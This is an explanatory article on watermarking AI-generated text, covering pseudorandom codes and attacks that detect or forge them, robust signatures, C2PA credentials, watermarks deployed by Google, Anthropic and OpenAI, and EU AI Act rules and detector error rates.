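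With this code, the watermark also survives a limited share of insertions, deletions and substitutions, even if the editor knows the secret key and has unlimited computing power. This is consistent with the theorem that no watermark can resist every rewriting, because the theorem doesn't limit the edits. A provider could publish the key so that anyone can check for the watermark, without weakening its robustness. But the watermark would then no longer be invisible, and anyone could forge it, because the same key also produces codewords. Robust signatures are an attempt to solve that problem.

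The share of edits that the watermark is guaranteed to survive may be tiny. The theorem shows only that this share is above zero and doesn't shrink as texts get longer. For text with an entropy of α bits per token, the share is roughly proportional to α^7, so halving the entropy reduces it by a factor of about 128.

### Counting where two responses agree

The secret shuffle hides the positions where two codewords agree, but not the number of such positions. Liu and Sakzad's test uses this by counting the positions at which two responses written under the same key have matching symbols. The count doesn't depend on the key, because the shuffle moves both symbols of a pair to the same new position and the relabelling keeps equal symbols equal.

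In a small code with 17 positions, 16 symbols and *k* = 2, two random strings match in two or more positions about 29 per cent of the time, while two different codewords without noise never do. Noise hides most of this difference because it destroys real matches and creates accidental ones. If each symbol consists of four bits and sampling flips 15 per cent of the bits, a symbol stays intact 52 per cent of the time in one response and only 27 per cent of the time in both. A single pair of responses therefore provides very little evidence, but the test adds up the evidence from all pairs.

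Let ρ be the probability that a symbol survives. If *n* is about equal to *q*, each pair provides an amount of evidence *D* of about ρ^(4*k*)/(2·*k*!), and the number of responses needed for about 0.14 per cent errors of either type is

*T* ≈ 6/√*D*.

A larger *k* makes the watermark much harder to notice, but it also means that more symbols must survive for the provider's decoder to work. With the best-known efficient decoder for this code, *k* can't exceed about *n*ρ².

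For the same reason, the code cannot use every word of ordinary text. If sampling flips more than 29.3 per cent of the bits on average, this method cannot decode any code with *k* ≥ 2, however long the response. Both GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B exceed that limit. Liu and Sakzad therefore restrict the watermark to choices where both options have a probability of at least 0.2, as in the weather sentence. This cuts the average share of flipped bits to about 15 or 16 per cent, but leaves only 3.5 usable bits per token for GPT-2 and 1.6 for Llama-2-7B.

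The table shows how many responses the test would need, and how long each response would have to be for that number to reach 2^128. The ranges reflect random replacement of an additional 10 or 20 per cent of the symbols, as editing might do.

| Model | Responses of 300 words | Responses of 500 words | Length for 2^128 | Length for 2^128 if both options need at least 0.3 or 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
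| GPT-2 | 2^48 to 2^58 | 2^64 to 2^85 | 1,000 to 1,600 words | 400 to 560 words |
| Llama-2-7B | 2^29 to 2^32 | 2^39 to 2^42 | 3,500 to 4,400 words | 1,010 to 1,430 words |

The last column shows that the provider's choice of threshold matters as much as the model. A stricter threshold leaves fewer bits, but they are so much more reliable that the provider can use a larger *k*.

The lower figures are far below the usual cryptographic target, but most of them are still beyond any real attacker. At the ChatGPT prices of early 2024, 2^29 responses, or about 540 million, would have cost about $750,000. A government or a large company could conceivably pay that, if the provider didn't notice. 2^48 responses would have cost almost $400 billion. By comparison, Gloaguen and colleagues could detect a green list for less than $3.

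Counting responses is a stricter measure than the usual count of computational steps. Comparing every pair among 2^58 responses would take more than 2^115 steps, although Liu and Sakzad mention a faster method for small *k*. A provider can also replace the key long before anyone could collect enough responses under it.

Liu and Sakzad ran the test only on codes with 17 symbols, far shorter than those behind the table's figures. With *k* = 3, a thousand GPT-2 responses were enough to separate watermarked from ordinary text perfectly. The computation required mostly matched the prediction to within 0.3 bits, or about 23 per cent. This supports the formula, but the figures for 300 words and more are calculations that no one has checked by experiment.

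The attacker in these experiments was also told which word choices carried the code. A real attacker would have to work this out from the model's probabilities. The provider's detector has a similar problem, since it usually lacks the prompt and can't recompute exactly which choices were uncertain enough to carry the code.

### What a proof about growth leaves open

Liu and Sakzad's test does not refute the conjecture by Christ, Golowich and colleagues. For the Reed–Solomon version, Christ, Golowich and colleagues set *k* to *n*^(1/5) and allow the attacker any number of samples polynomial in *n*. Liu and Sakzad show that their test needs about 2^(*k* log *k*) responses, which eventually exceeds every polynomial as *n* grows.

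For codes of practical length, however, *n*^(1/5) would be a poor choice. With *n* = 1,024, *k* is only 4, and if half the symbols survive, the formula gives about 10,600 responses. Raising that number to 2^128 would take a *k* of about 33, and therefore a codeword of 33^5, or about 39 million, symbols. Christ, Golowich and colleagues remark that the exponent 1/5 is unimportant, because their proofs work for any *k* that grows as a power of *n*. The same kind of proof also covers the largest *k* that the decoder can handle, for which Liu and Sakzad's formula gives about 126 bits with only 128 symbols.

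A provider therefore can't derive a safe text length from the proof. It has to estimate how much computation the best-known attack needs at the lengths it will use, as cryptographers do for AES, and repeat the estimate when someone finds a better attack. Liu and Sakzad's figures are upper limits on security, because they describe only one test.

Failures of invisibility also differ in their consequences. If the only known test needs hundreds of millions of responses, the watermark can hardly have a noticeable effect on the quality of any one answer. Recovering the hidden parity checks is more serious, because an attacker who has them can recognise the watermark in later texts and check whether an edit has removed it.

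Providers can't avoid these newer assumptions by building the code from AES. *Separating Pseudorandom Codes from Local Oracles* (2025) states that all known pseudorandom codes depend on the hardness of some coding problem. It also proves that a binary code that withstands a constant share of random errors can't be built from certain other cryptographic tools used as black boxes, that is, only through their inputs and outputs. According to Christ, Golowich and colleagues, this and a parallel result together rule out such constructions from idealised random functions and public-key encryption. The 2023 scheme could rely on one-way functions alone because it tolerates so few errors.

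Two papers from June 2026 propose further assumptions based on the McEliece cryptosystem, which hides an efficiently decodable code behind a scrambled public table. *Chosen Ciphertext Secure Pseudorandom Codes in the Standard Model* (Döttling, Joux and colleagues, 2026) adds sparse random noise to that table to obscure the algebraic structure that known attacks exploit. *Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes from Distorted McEliece Assumptions* (Dyseryn, Francati and Venturi, 2026) multiplies the table by a second table with only a few ones in each row. Both constructions allow public encoding, which Christ, Golowich and colleagues didn't know how to achieve with shuffled codes. Cryptographers have had about six months to look for attacks on them, compared with more than 25 years for AES.

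## Watermarks as proof of origin: signatures and unforgeability

Suppose a website publishes an article that falsely accuses a politician of taking bribes, and an AI company's detector finds the company's watermark in it. By the detector's formula, only one human text in a billion would score that high. The company denies that its model wrote the article, and the politician sues.

Soundness can't decide the case, because its one-in-a-billion figure applies only if the writer had no contact with the model's output. Nobody can show that, and the writer may have spent months studying the chatbot's answers. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander et al., 2026) mentions another way to frame a provider, which is to insert a name into a defamatory sentence.

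The court would also have to decide who runs the test. In *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*, Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2023) consider it unreasonable to ask a company accused of producing a text whether the text carries its own watermark. The company also cannot publish its secret key, because anyone could then forge the watermark. The court needs evidence that anyone can check but only the company can produce. Digital signatures provide this for ordinary files.

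### Why an ordinary signature is too strict

A signer generates a secret key and a matching public key. The signer uses the secret key to compute a signature, a short string of bits that depends on the whole message. Anyone can use the public key to check that the signature belongs to exactly that message. In a secure scheme, nobody without the secret key can efficiently sign a new message, even after seeing many signed ones.

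Correcting a spelling mistake in a digitally signed text makes the signature fail, which is right for a contract but not for a watermark. A watermark also has to be in the words themselves, because an attached signature is lost when someone copies only a paragraph.

### A signature hidden in the words

Fairoze and colleagues embed an ordinary digital signature in the text. The software first generates a short passage in the usual way and signs a hash of it. It adds redundancy to the signature with an error-correcting code, then masks the result with a second hash of the same passage so the bits look random.

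The next words encode these bits, with two bits in each stretch of 16 characters in the most compact version. The model generates candidates for each stretch until the software finds one whose hash gives the right two bits, which takes four attempts on average. The detector hashes the same stretches, removes the mask and checks the signature with the public key. It doesn't need a statistical threshold, because an unrelated text would practically never contain a valid signature.

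Sometimes there is only one likely next word, even if its hash does not match the hidden string. For example, after "The largest carnivore of the Cretaceous period was the Tyrannosaurus", the next word is almost certainly "Rex". The error-correcting code allows for up to two such mismatches but lengthens the hidden string from 328 to 360 bits.

In tests with Mistral 7B, GPT-4 Turbo rated the watermarked texts about as highly as ordinary output. But the average scores were only 27 to 40 out of 100 for every method, including ordinary sampling, and they varied so much that the test could easily have missed a small loss of quality.

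The main drawbacks are length and fragility. Even in the compact version, one signature took more than 1,000 tokens, while the chatbot-style answers Milis and colleagues generated for their own tests averaged 360. Each hash also includes all the earlier stretches, so changing one letter near the beginning scrambles about half of the later bits, far more than the error-correcting code can fix. The proof guarantees detection only if about 2,000 consecutive tokens, roughly twice the length of one signature, survive unchanged. Fairoze and colleagues acknowledge that the watermark is easy to remove.

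Their guarantee against forgery is also weaker than it sounds. They prove that a flagged text must share a run of characters with a genuine response, but the run only has to be as long as the signed passage, which was 16 or 32 characters in the experiments. The phrase "The Prime Minister", at 18 characters, is long enough to meet the shorter requirement. A longer signed passage would strengthen the guarantee, but in their construction it would also lengthen every later stretch and therefore the whole watermark.

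Another early proposal, *An Unforgeable Publicly Verifiable Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), used separate neural networks to write and detect the mark and had no cryptographic proof. Its analysis of editing attacks assumed the attacker had no access to the detector, although the scheme was meant to make the detector public.

### Signatures that tolerate small changes

Lin and colleagues replaced the ordinary signature with one that survives limited editing. Their definition considers an efficient attacker who collects responses from the model and then produces a text ζ. Except with negligible probability, it requires that

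Ver(vk, ζ) = 1 ⟺ Φ(ζ, *y*) = 1 for some response *y* that the attacker received.

Ver is the detector, vk is its key, and Φ is a rule that returns 1 if ζ is close to some part of *y*. The right-to-left direction of the statement is robustness, and the left-to-right direction is unforgeability.

Unlike soundness, unforgeability would protect a student who reads a chatbot's answer and then writes an essay in different words. It would also make a match in a rival model's output strong evidence of copying. A model trained on green-list text can reproduce the pattern in new sentences, but with an unforgeable watermark, its output would pass only if it was close to something the original model had written.

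The construction uses a property-preserving hash *h*. Anyone can compute from *h*(*y*) and *h*(ζ) alone whether the texts *y* and ζ are close, whereas an ordinary hash shows only whether they are identical. The closeness test is reliable even if an attacker who knows *h* chose both texts. To sign a block of text *y*, the provider computes *h*(*y*) and signs it with an ordinary signature scheme to get τ. The robust signature is the pair (*h*(*y*), τ). A verifier who has a possibly edited block ζ checks that τ is valid for *h*(*y*), then compares *h*(*y*) with *h*(ζ).

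A forger would have to produce an ordinary signature on a new hash or find a distant text that the hash wrongly classifies as close. Lin and colleagues prove that either would break one of the two underlying tools, so the robust signature is as secure as those tools.

The software writes the response in blocks of equal length and hides the robust signature of each block in the next one. The hiding method must also survive edits, so Lin and colleagues use a pseudorandom code in one version of the scheme.

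Such a code can't provide unforgeability alone. Suppose sampling flips 15 per cent of a codeword's bits, and a text counts as a copy of the response if the two differ in at most 10 per cent of their bits. The decoder would then accept the undamaged codeword, although it differs too much from the response to be a copy. The signature prevents this forgery because it covers the response itself.

Detection requires two neighbouring blocks to be close to the original, but a match guarantees only that the first one is. Lin and colleagues can extend this guarantee by checking a longer chain of blocks, which covers every block in the chain except the last.

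### Recovering the original passage

A robust signature can also reveal what the model originally wrote. Suppose the original block is 10110, someone has changed it to 10010, and the hash shows whether a string differs from the original in at most two places. The verifier flips the bits of the edited block from left to right, keeping each change, until the test fails. Here 00010 passes and 01010 fails, so 00010 must differ from the original in exactly two places.

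The verifier then flips each bit of 00010 separately. Flipping a wrong bit leaves one difference, so the test passes, while flipping a correct bit leaves three, so it fails. The first and third bits are wrong, and correcting them gives 10110. Lin and colleagues prove that this method works for every property-preserving hash that measures the number of differing bits. Their final scheme uses a simpler hash, built from an error-correcting code and an ordinary hash function, that allows the same recovery.

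A teacher could use the recovered passage to see what a student copied from the chatbot and judge whether that use was allowed. The guarantee also covers recovery, so an attacker can't make the verifier recover a passage that the model never wrote. But recovery can expose private information. If someone replaces a patient's name in a chatbot-drafted letter with another of the same length and then publishes the letter, anyone able to run the recovery could restore the original name.

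### The secret-key and public-key versions

In the secret-key version, the provider keeps the decoding key of the pseudorandom code secret, and the watermark tolerates substitutions in a fixed share of the bits. When the detector checks pairs of blocks, the watermark remains unforgeable even if the verification key leaks, because that key doesn't include the signing key. A provider could therefore give the verification key to a school without letting the school forge text.

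The theorem requires unpredictable text, but its condition as printed cannot be met. It requires at least 4√(1/2 − ε) bits of min-entropy (a measure based on the most probable outcome) per binary digit, where ε is the share of bits that sampling flips and is below 1/4. This is always more than 2 bits, and a binary digit can carry at most 1. A sharper estimate could probably repair the theorem, since sampling flips nothing when both options are equally likely. Even then, sampling would have to flip fewer than a quarter of the bits, and in Liu and Sakzad's measurements the share was well above that for both GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B.

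Robust signatures also take up a lot of space. To recover a block after 1 per cent of its bits have changed, the hash must distinguish all the possible sets of changes, so it must be at least 8 per cent as long as the block. A rough calculation suggests that a text could carry a hidden message only about 3.5 per cent of its own length at GPT-2's rate of sampling errors, and about 0.9 per cent at Llama-2-7B's.

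For the public-key version, Lin and colleagues adapt the embedding method of Fairoze and colleagues. Anyone can run the detector. The proof uses the random oracle model, a common idealisation that treats the hash functions as perfectly random tables. The first stretch of every block must survive unchanged, and the rest tolerates a smaller share of errors as blocks get longer. If each stretch has 100 binary digits (about six tokens) and the hash and signature together have 584 bits, a block must be much longer than 58,400 digits, or about 3,400 tokens. The paper contains proofs but no implementation, and neither version is ready for a chatbot at these sizes.

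Both versions cover only substitutions, because a deleted word shifts everything after it in the block. Lin and colleagues expect that similar signatures could allow for insertions and deletions, but they have not constructed such signatures.

### How close is close enough?

Suppose a chatbot writes 200 tokens of advice that include "Never take this medicine with alcohol", and someone changes "Never" to "Always". If each word is one token of 17 bits, the change affects at most 17 of 3,400 bits, or 0.5 per cent. A scheme designed to allow differences of up to 1 per cent would accept the altered advice as the model's text.

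A stricter limit wouldn't solve this, because correcting a misspelt word can change just as many digits. The rule also wrongly counts a paraphrase that keeps the whole meaning as far from the original.

Measuring meaning directly can make forgery possible again. Lin and colleagues describe later work in which Fairoze and others tried this for images, using neural networks to judge whether two pictures looked alike. The researchers could easily find pairs of pictures that looked different to people but that the networks scored as almost identical. A forger could use such a pair to pass off a new picture as a copy of a genuine one.

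Recovery is more useful here because a verifier who restores "Never" can see that someone reversed the advice. But recovery doesn't show who made the change, and it doesn't cover the last block of the matching passage.

Even an exact match doesn't show whose ideas a text contains. If someone writes a defamatory article and asks a chatbot to translate it, the translation is genuine model output. Anthropic warns that text carrying Claude's mark may come from a person who used Claude only to proofread, translate or summarise. An unforgeable watermark links a text to a key, but a court would still need to see the conversation to decide who was responsible.

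### Convincing someone who doesn't have the key

A court may also need evidence that outsiders can check. In *Ideal Pseudorandom Code, Revisited* (August 2026), Cao argued that detection by pseudorandom codes can't provide this. If public information could explain why the decoder accepts a previously unseen codeword, the same information would distinguish codewords from random strings, and the code would no longer be pseudorandom. Detection is therefore "inherently designated-verifier", meaning that it can convince only people the provider has equipped to check.

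Cao allows exceptions for constructions that use a secret trapdoor or an idealised setup. The public-key scheme by Lin and colleagues doesn't conflict with this result, because it hides its signatures without a pseudorandom code and relies on idealised hash functions. Its watermark is also invisible only to people who lack the public key.

The limit applies to the code, not to a signature hidden inside it. In the secret-key version by Lin and colleagues, someone with the decoding key can extract the robust signature and show it to the court with the block it belongs to. Anyone can then check the pair with the provider's public signature key, so the court would need the key holder to find the signature but would not have to trust their claim that it is valid.

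Cao also considers attackers who take over a participant partway through and obtain its secrets. Codes based on parity checks, like the main construction by Christ and Gunn, can't meet the strictest definition of security against such attackers. Cao sketches codes that could, but one of them needs indistinguishability obfuscation, a method of scrambling programs that is far too slow for practical use.

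### Publishing half of the key

Milis and colleagues propose a compromise that works on text of ordinary length but has no proof of unforgeability. A provider using TextSeal, which has two keys, could publish one key and keep the other secret. Anyone could then run a weaker test, while only the provider could run the full test.

Their experiments confirm that publishing both keys and a detector that scores every token would be dangerous. Under those conditions, replacing 10 per cent of the words in human-written answers made 48 per cent of those answers pass as watermarked. When the detector answered only yes or no, 0.1 per cent passed, the same as without access to a detector.

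If the provider keeps one key secret, a forger can raise only the public score. The public and secret scores are equal on average in genuine text, so an imbalance between them suggests forgery. To test for this, the provider subtracts the secret score from the public score for each token. It then flips the signs of these differences at random many times and counts how often the resulting imbalance is at least as large as the original. The strongest forgery attack fooled the watermark test on almost all the human-written texts, but the imbalance test caught most of those forgeries.

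This protects the provider more than the public, because outsiders still can't run the test that exposes a forgery. It also wouldn't catch someone who inserts a politician's name into a genuine response, since changing one word affects both scores about equally.

### Signed files

Files can carry exact signatures because they have room for a label beside the content. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes an open standard for such labels, called Content Credentials. A camera or program records how it made or changed a file, ties the record to the content, and signs it. According to C2PA, trust depends on who is associated with the signing key, and a certificate authority confirms that identity. C2PA (2025) also keeps lists of trusted certificate authorities and of services that certify when someone signed a file. Unlike a watermark alone, a dated signature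 could show that a file existed before a key leaked.

Anthropic attaches these credentials to images and other supported files that Claude generates. Anyone can check them with a free online tool, which isn't possible with Claude's text watermark. But the credentials can disappear when someone converts, resaves or screenshots a file, and Milis and colleagues note that the standard doesn't apply to plain text.

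A valid signature also shows only that a device signed the file. In September 2025, a photographer found that Nikon's Z6 III camera would sign pictures it hadn't taken. *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*, from heise online, explains that the camera's multiple-exposure function could merge an image from another source with one of its own and certify the result as authentic. Nobody had to break the cryptography or steal a key. In a later demonstration, the camera signed an exact copy of an AI-generated picture.

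Nikon suspended the service and then revoked every certificate it had issued, so photographers who had taken genuine pictures lost their evidence too. In a notice reproduced in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice*, the company told users that the credentials on their images "cannot be used as proof of provenance".

Nikon's revocations did not take effect everywhere. According to Nikon's manual, a camera keeps showing a revoked certificate as valid until its owner connects it to Nikon's cloud service. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reported that online checking tools still accepted images from cameras whose certificates Nikon had revoked. C2PA's software already included code to look up revocations, but Nikon couldn't make the operators of those tools use it.

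## What deployed text watermarks promise and what European law requires

Plain text has nowhere to store a signed label, so companies that watermark their chatbots' text use a secret key to guide the choice of words. Google has done this in Gemini since 2024, according to Every's *Claude's Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI followed in the second half of 2026 to comply with European rules that took effect on 2 August.

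### Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT

Anthropic announced in August that new Claude models would use a version of SynthID-Text, Google's tournament method. By early December, its list of watermarked models included all its current ones and some as old as Claude Opus 3. The watermark applies worldwide because Anthropic doesn't yet have a durable way to limit it to one region. The company hasn't published its exact settings, such as the number of layers in its tournament.

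OpenAI developed its own method, textGrain. ChatGPT's text carries this watermark only in the EU, but developers anywhere can switch it on in products they build with OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, published on 5 October, describes text watermarking and detection as "early technologies with significant limitations".

At each step, textGrain prepares several adjusted versions of the model's probabilities that average to the original. OpenAI explains that the key selects one version, and the software then draws the token from it with fresh randomness. In the weather sentence, one version might give "grey" a probability of 0.9 and another 0.3, which average to the original 0.6. Someone with the key can work out which version applied and check whether the text tends to contain the words that version made more likely. A user who repeats a prompt can still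 get a different answer.

The watermark gets stronger as the versions move further apart. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) expresses the limit as β, the largest share of the choice's entropy that knowing the version may remove. The original probabilities have an entropy of 0.97 bits, while the two versions above have 0.47 and 0.88, or 0.675 on average. Knowing the version therefore removes about 0.30 of the 0.97 bits, so β would have to be at least about 0.3. A larger β makes detection easier but leaves less variety among the answers to one prompt. OpenAI says it chose textGrain over SynthID-Text and Meta's TextSeal because it wanted more control over this balance.

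*OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) also reports that, with the detector set to a false positive rate of 1 per cent, OpenAI found the watermark in about 80 per cent of 200-token passages on psychology and 95 per cent of 400-token passages. Psychology seems to be a favourable subject for detection. When OpenAI tested prompts on many topics in the EU's 24 official languages, detection ranged from 42 per cent for Romanian to 69 per cent for Spanish. OpenAI then strengthened the watermark for languages below 60 per cent.

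Meta, Microsoft and Mistral have signed the same European code of practice as Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The European Commission's list of signatories doesn't show which text watermark each company uses, or whether it has deployed one yet.

### What Anthropic claims for a detected mark

Anthropic claims only that a detected mark shows Claude was probably involved at some point. The mark can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited, and someone may have changed the text afterwards. The mark also doesn't identify the user or establish who owns the text. OpenAI gives similar warnings about its watermark.

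The absence of a watermark doesn't show whether a person or a model wrote a text. A model's text may have no detectable mark because it is short, requires exact wording, has been reworded, or came from another company's model. OpenAI's *Content provenance*, a guide for developers, recommends treating a negative result as a lack of evidence and adding human review to high-stakes automated decisions.

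Anthropic also warns that six older models, including Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, may not carry the watermark reliably if a developer changes the temperature, top_k or top_p from its default. These settings change the probabilities from which the software draws each token. Temperature *T* raises every probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. At *T* = 0.2, the probability of "grey" rises from 0.6 to about 0.88, and that of "overcast" falls from 0.4 to about 0.12. Top_k keeps only the *k* most probable tokens, while top_p keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability reaches *p*. Setting top_k to 1 or top_p to 0.5 leaves only "grey".

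A tournament between identical candidates can't add a watermark. Even at *T* = 0.2, where "overcast" still has a chance of being chosen, the chosen word's average g-value in the first layer drops from 0.62 to about 0.55, while the average in unwatermarked text is 0.5. A detector using that layer would need more than five times as many such choices to reach the same confidence.

This explains why low settings weaken the watermark, but it can't fully explain Anthropic's warning. The warning covers every non-default value, even though a higher temperature leaves more entropy for the watermark. It also doesn't apply to newer models, which would lose entropy in the same way. Anthropic doesn't give the reason, which may be partly the software that runs the older models.

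### Article 50(2) and the code of practice

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. Their technical solutions must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible", with allowance for the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. The duty began on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December. The European Commission lists exemptions for standard editing and, more narrowly, for some business-to-business and industrial uses.

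Independent experts wrote the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) to turn this short article into concrete measures. Signing is voluntary, but the Commission offers signatories a simpler way to show that they comply. It has since judged the code adequate. By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed at least one of its two sections, and 103 of them had signed the section for providers.

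The law doesn't require a watermark. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the documents, notes that the Commission's guidelines list watermarks as one option alongside metadata, logging and other methods. The code makes watermarks mandatory for signatories. Images, audio, video and text inside formatted files such as PDFs generally need both signed metadata and a watermark. Free-form text can't carry metadata, so a watermark is enough. Signatories must watermark text longer than 200 tokens, although according to the code the watermark may be less reliable at that length than in very long text. They may also keep a log of outputs for comparison, but logging alone doesn't satisfy the code.

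To assess reliability, signatories must measure error rates on texts of different lengths and subjects, including texts their own system did not produce. For robustness, they must consider ordinary changes such as word substitution, paraphrasing and repeated translation, as well as deliberate removal and copying of the mark. The code sets no maximum false positive rate or minimum detection rate. Each company tests against its own benchmarks until recognised ones exist.

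A single paraphrase usually removes SynthID-Text's watermark, so a provider that relies on it can meet the robustness requirement only because that requirement applies "to the extent technically feasible". Regulators will have to decide how much failure to allow under that phrase. They will also have trouble comparing companies that choose their own test texts, as OpenAI's results for psychology and Romanian show.

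### Who can run the detector

The code normally requires signatories to offer a free detection tool to everyone who may see the content. It allows an exception for watermarks in free-form text, because weak or misleading results could confuse the public. Signatories must still give access to verified experts with a legitimate need, such as regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, schools and civil society groups. The exception is meant to end when more reliable methods become standard.

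Anthropic's detector is in private preview for organisations of these kinds and for selected companies that have to check their own Claude output. Most people therefore can't test a text for Claude's mark, as Stellman pointed out in November in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (2026). On its *Content Provenance API* page, OpenAI offers access to its text detector only to academic and research organisations. This looks narrower than the code's list, which also includes regulators and the media, unless OpenAI gives those groups access in some other way.

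A student accused of using Claude would have to ask an approved organisation to repeat the test. The code gives the student some protection by requiring detectors to let users download a signed result with a timestamp and a hash of the tested text. This record can prove which text the school submitted and when, but not that the detector was right.

Signatories must also protect the detector if uncontrolled access could endanger the watermark. The code encourages query limits, which make it harder to learn the key's pattern from the detector's results. OpenAI's guide also forbids repeated queries for that purpose. Another defence is to look for hundreds of submissions that differ by only a word, but this is harder under the code because providers must delete the submitted text immediately after the test. They may keep limited traffic logs to prevent abuse.

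A provider that replaces its detector must ensure the new one recognises previously marked text. This protects honest users' evidence but obliges the provider to keep testing for old keys, which adds false positives unless the provider raises the threshold. The code has no specific rule for leaked watermark keys, which leaves open whether the provider should keep accepting them.

By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their detectors work together. One option is a shared way to send a text to the relevant detectors. If a text went to ten companies' detectors, each with a false positive rate of one in 1,000, about one human-written text in 100 would be falsely flagged at least once. Another option is a public signpost in the content that shows which detector to use. This would avoid most of the extra tests. In plain text, however, the signpost would have to be in the words, so anyone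 could see that the text was marked.

### How often a flag is right

Suppose a platform checks one million human texts with a detector whose false positive rate is one in 1,000. It will wrongly flag about 1,000 of them. The share of all flags that are right depends on how many watermarked texts the platform receives as well. If the detector finds 80 per cent of those, the share is

0.8·*W* / (0.8·*W* + 1,000),

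where *W* is the number of watermarked texts. The table also shows the result for a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the level at which OpenAI reported its detection figures.

| Watermarked texts among one million human texts | Found by the detector | Flags that are right, at 1 in 1,000 | Flags that are right, at 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 7% | 0.8% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 44% | 7% |
| 10,000 | 8,000 | 89% | 44% |
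| 1,000,000 | 800,000 | 99.9% | 98.8% |

The same detector's flags can therefore be nearly always right on a website full of chatbot text and usually wrong in an archive of human letters. The table slightly overstates how well the stricter setting performs, because a higher threshold would also miss more watermarked texts. Paraphrasing lowers the share of flags that are correct. If half the people who use a chatbot reword its answers enough to escape detection, the number of correct flags falls by half while the number of false flags stays the same.

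These calculations assume that the actual false positive rate matches the advertised one. Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* with 1,000 random keys, usually on 10,000 unwatermarked texts from each of 12 collections. They aimed for a rate of 1 per cent and called a key bad if its actual rate exceeded 1.5 per cent.

SynthID-Text's trained detector has no formula for its threshold, so a threshold was set for each key using passages from a large collection of web text. On other passages from the same collection, practically no key was bad. On Python code, every key was bad, and with the average key the detector flagged more than a third of the human-written samples. At that rate, a platform that checked a million human-written code samples would get over 330,000 false flags. If it also checked 10,000 watermarked samples and the detector flagged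 8,000 of them, about 2 per cent of all its flags would be correct.

Thresholds also went out of date. When Dao and colleagues set them on web text from one year and tested them on text from later years, the trained detector got worse faster than any other. The simpler SynthID-Text detector, which averages the g-values and uses a formula, held up much better. At most 5.1 per cent of its keys were bad on any collection, compared with 4.5 per cent for Dao and colleagues' own version of textGrain.

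Detectors with a formula can guard against bad keys by using a much stricter threshold. To promise a false positive rate of at most 1 per cent, Dao and colleagues set the threshold at 0.0025 per cent, which is 0.5 per cent of 0.5 per cent. If more than 0.5 per cent of keys had a false positive rate above 0.5 per cent, the average over all keys would exceed 0.0025 per cent, which the formula rules out. The chance of drawing a bad key and the chance of a false flag under a good one add up to at most 1 per cent. In their tests, no key was bad at this threshold. Detection of 1,000-token texts fell from 97.8 to 93.4 per cent for the simpler SynthID-Text detector and stayed at 99.9 per cent for textGrain, but detection fell more for shorter texts.

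The evidence doesn't fully support the abstract's presentation of these results as failures of systems that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have deployed. Dao and colleagues used a public version of SynthID-Text and had to rebuild textGrain's detector from OpenAI's technical report. They suspect that Google uses the trained detector but couldn't confirm it. A company could also set a separate threshold for code. But the study shows that a threshold chosen on one kind of text can fail badly on another, so a school or court should ask a provider for its error rate on similar writing, measured with the key the provider uses.

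### Effects on the model's answers

All three companies report that their watermarks don't reduce quality. Besides its live experiment on Gemini, Google had people compare answers side by side, and they saw no difference in quality. Anthropic found no effect on the content, creativity or readability of Claude's text in internal tests. OpenAI found that its Astra model's benchmark scores with and without the watermark differed no more than scores usually do between runs, and that the watermark didn't change the share of thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

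Google published its figures, while Anthropic and OpenAI give only summaries. Ratings are good evidence about ordinary answers, since millions of users would probably notice a general decline, but much weaker evidence about rare decisions, such as whether a model refuses a dangerous request or chooses the right software tool. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives separate figures for these decisions. To measure a watermark's effect on them, a tester would have to run the same prompts many times with and without the watermark, and under several keys, because an effect that averages out across keys can still be present under the one key in use.

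### Tests on the live systems

Researchers ran the published forgery and removal attacks on local or research models, which they had usually watermarked themselves. Gloaguen, Jovanović and their colleagues tested commercial services in 2024, but only looked for signs of a watermark.

No one appears to have published an independent test of forgery, removal or false positives for the text watermarks now running in Gemini, Claude or ChatGPT. The local results may overstate the danger, because a live service can limit queries and change keys, or understate it, because the companies' settings may be weaker than the published ones. Outsiders can't measure removal or false positives without access to the detector. OpenAI has begun working with a small group of outside researchers, including Martin Vechev, whose group at ETH Zurich developed watermark stealing, and John Thickstun, who helped design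 the secret-list watermark.
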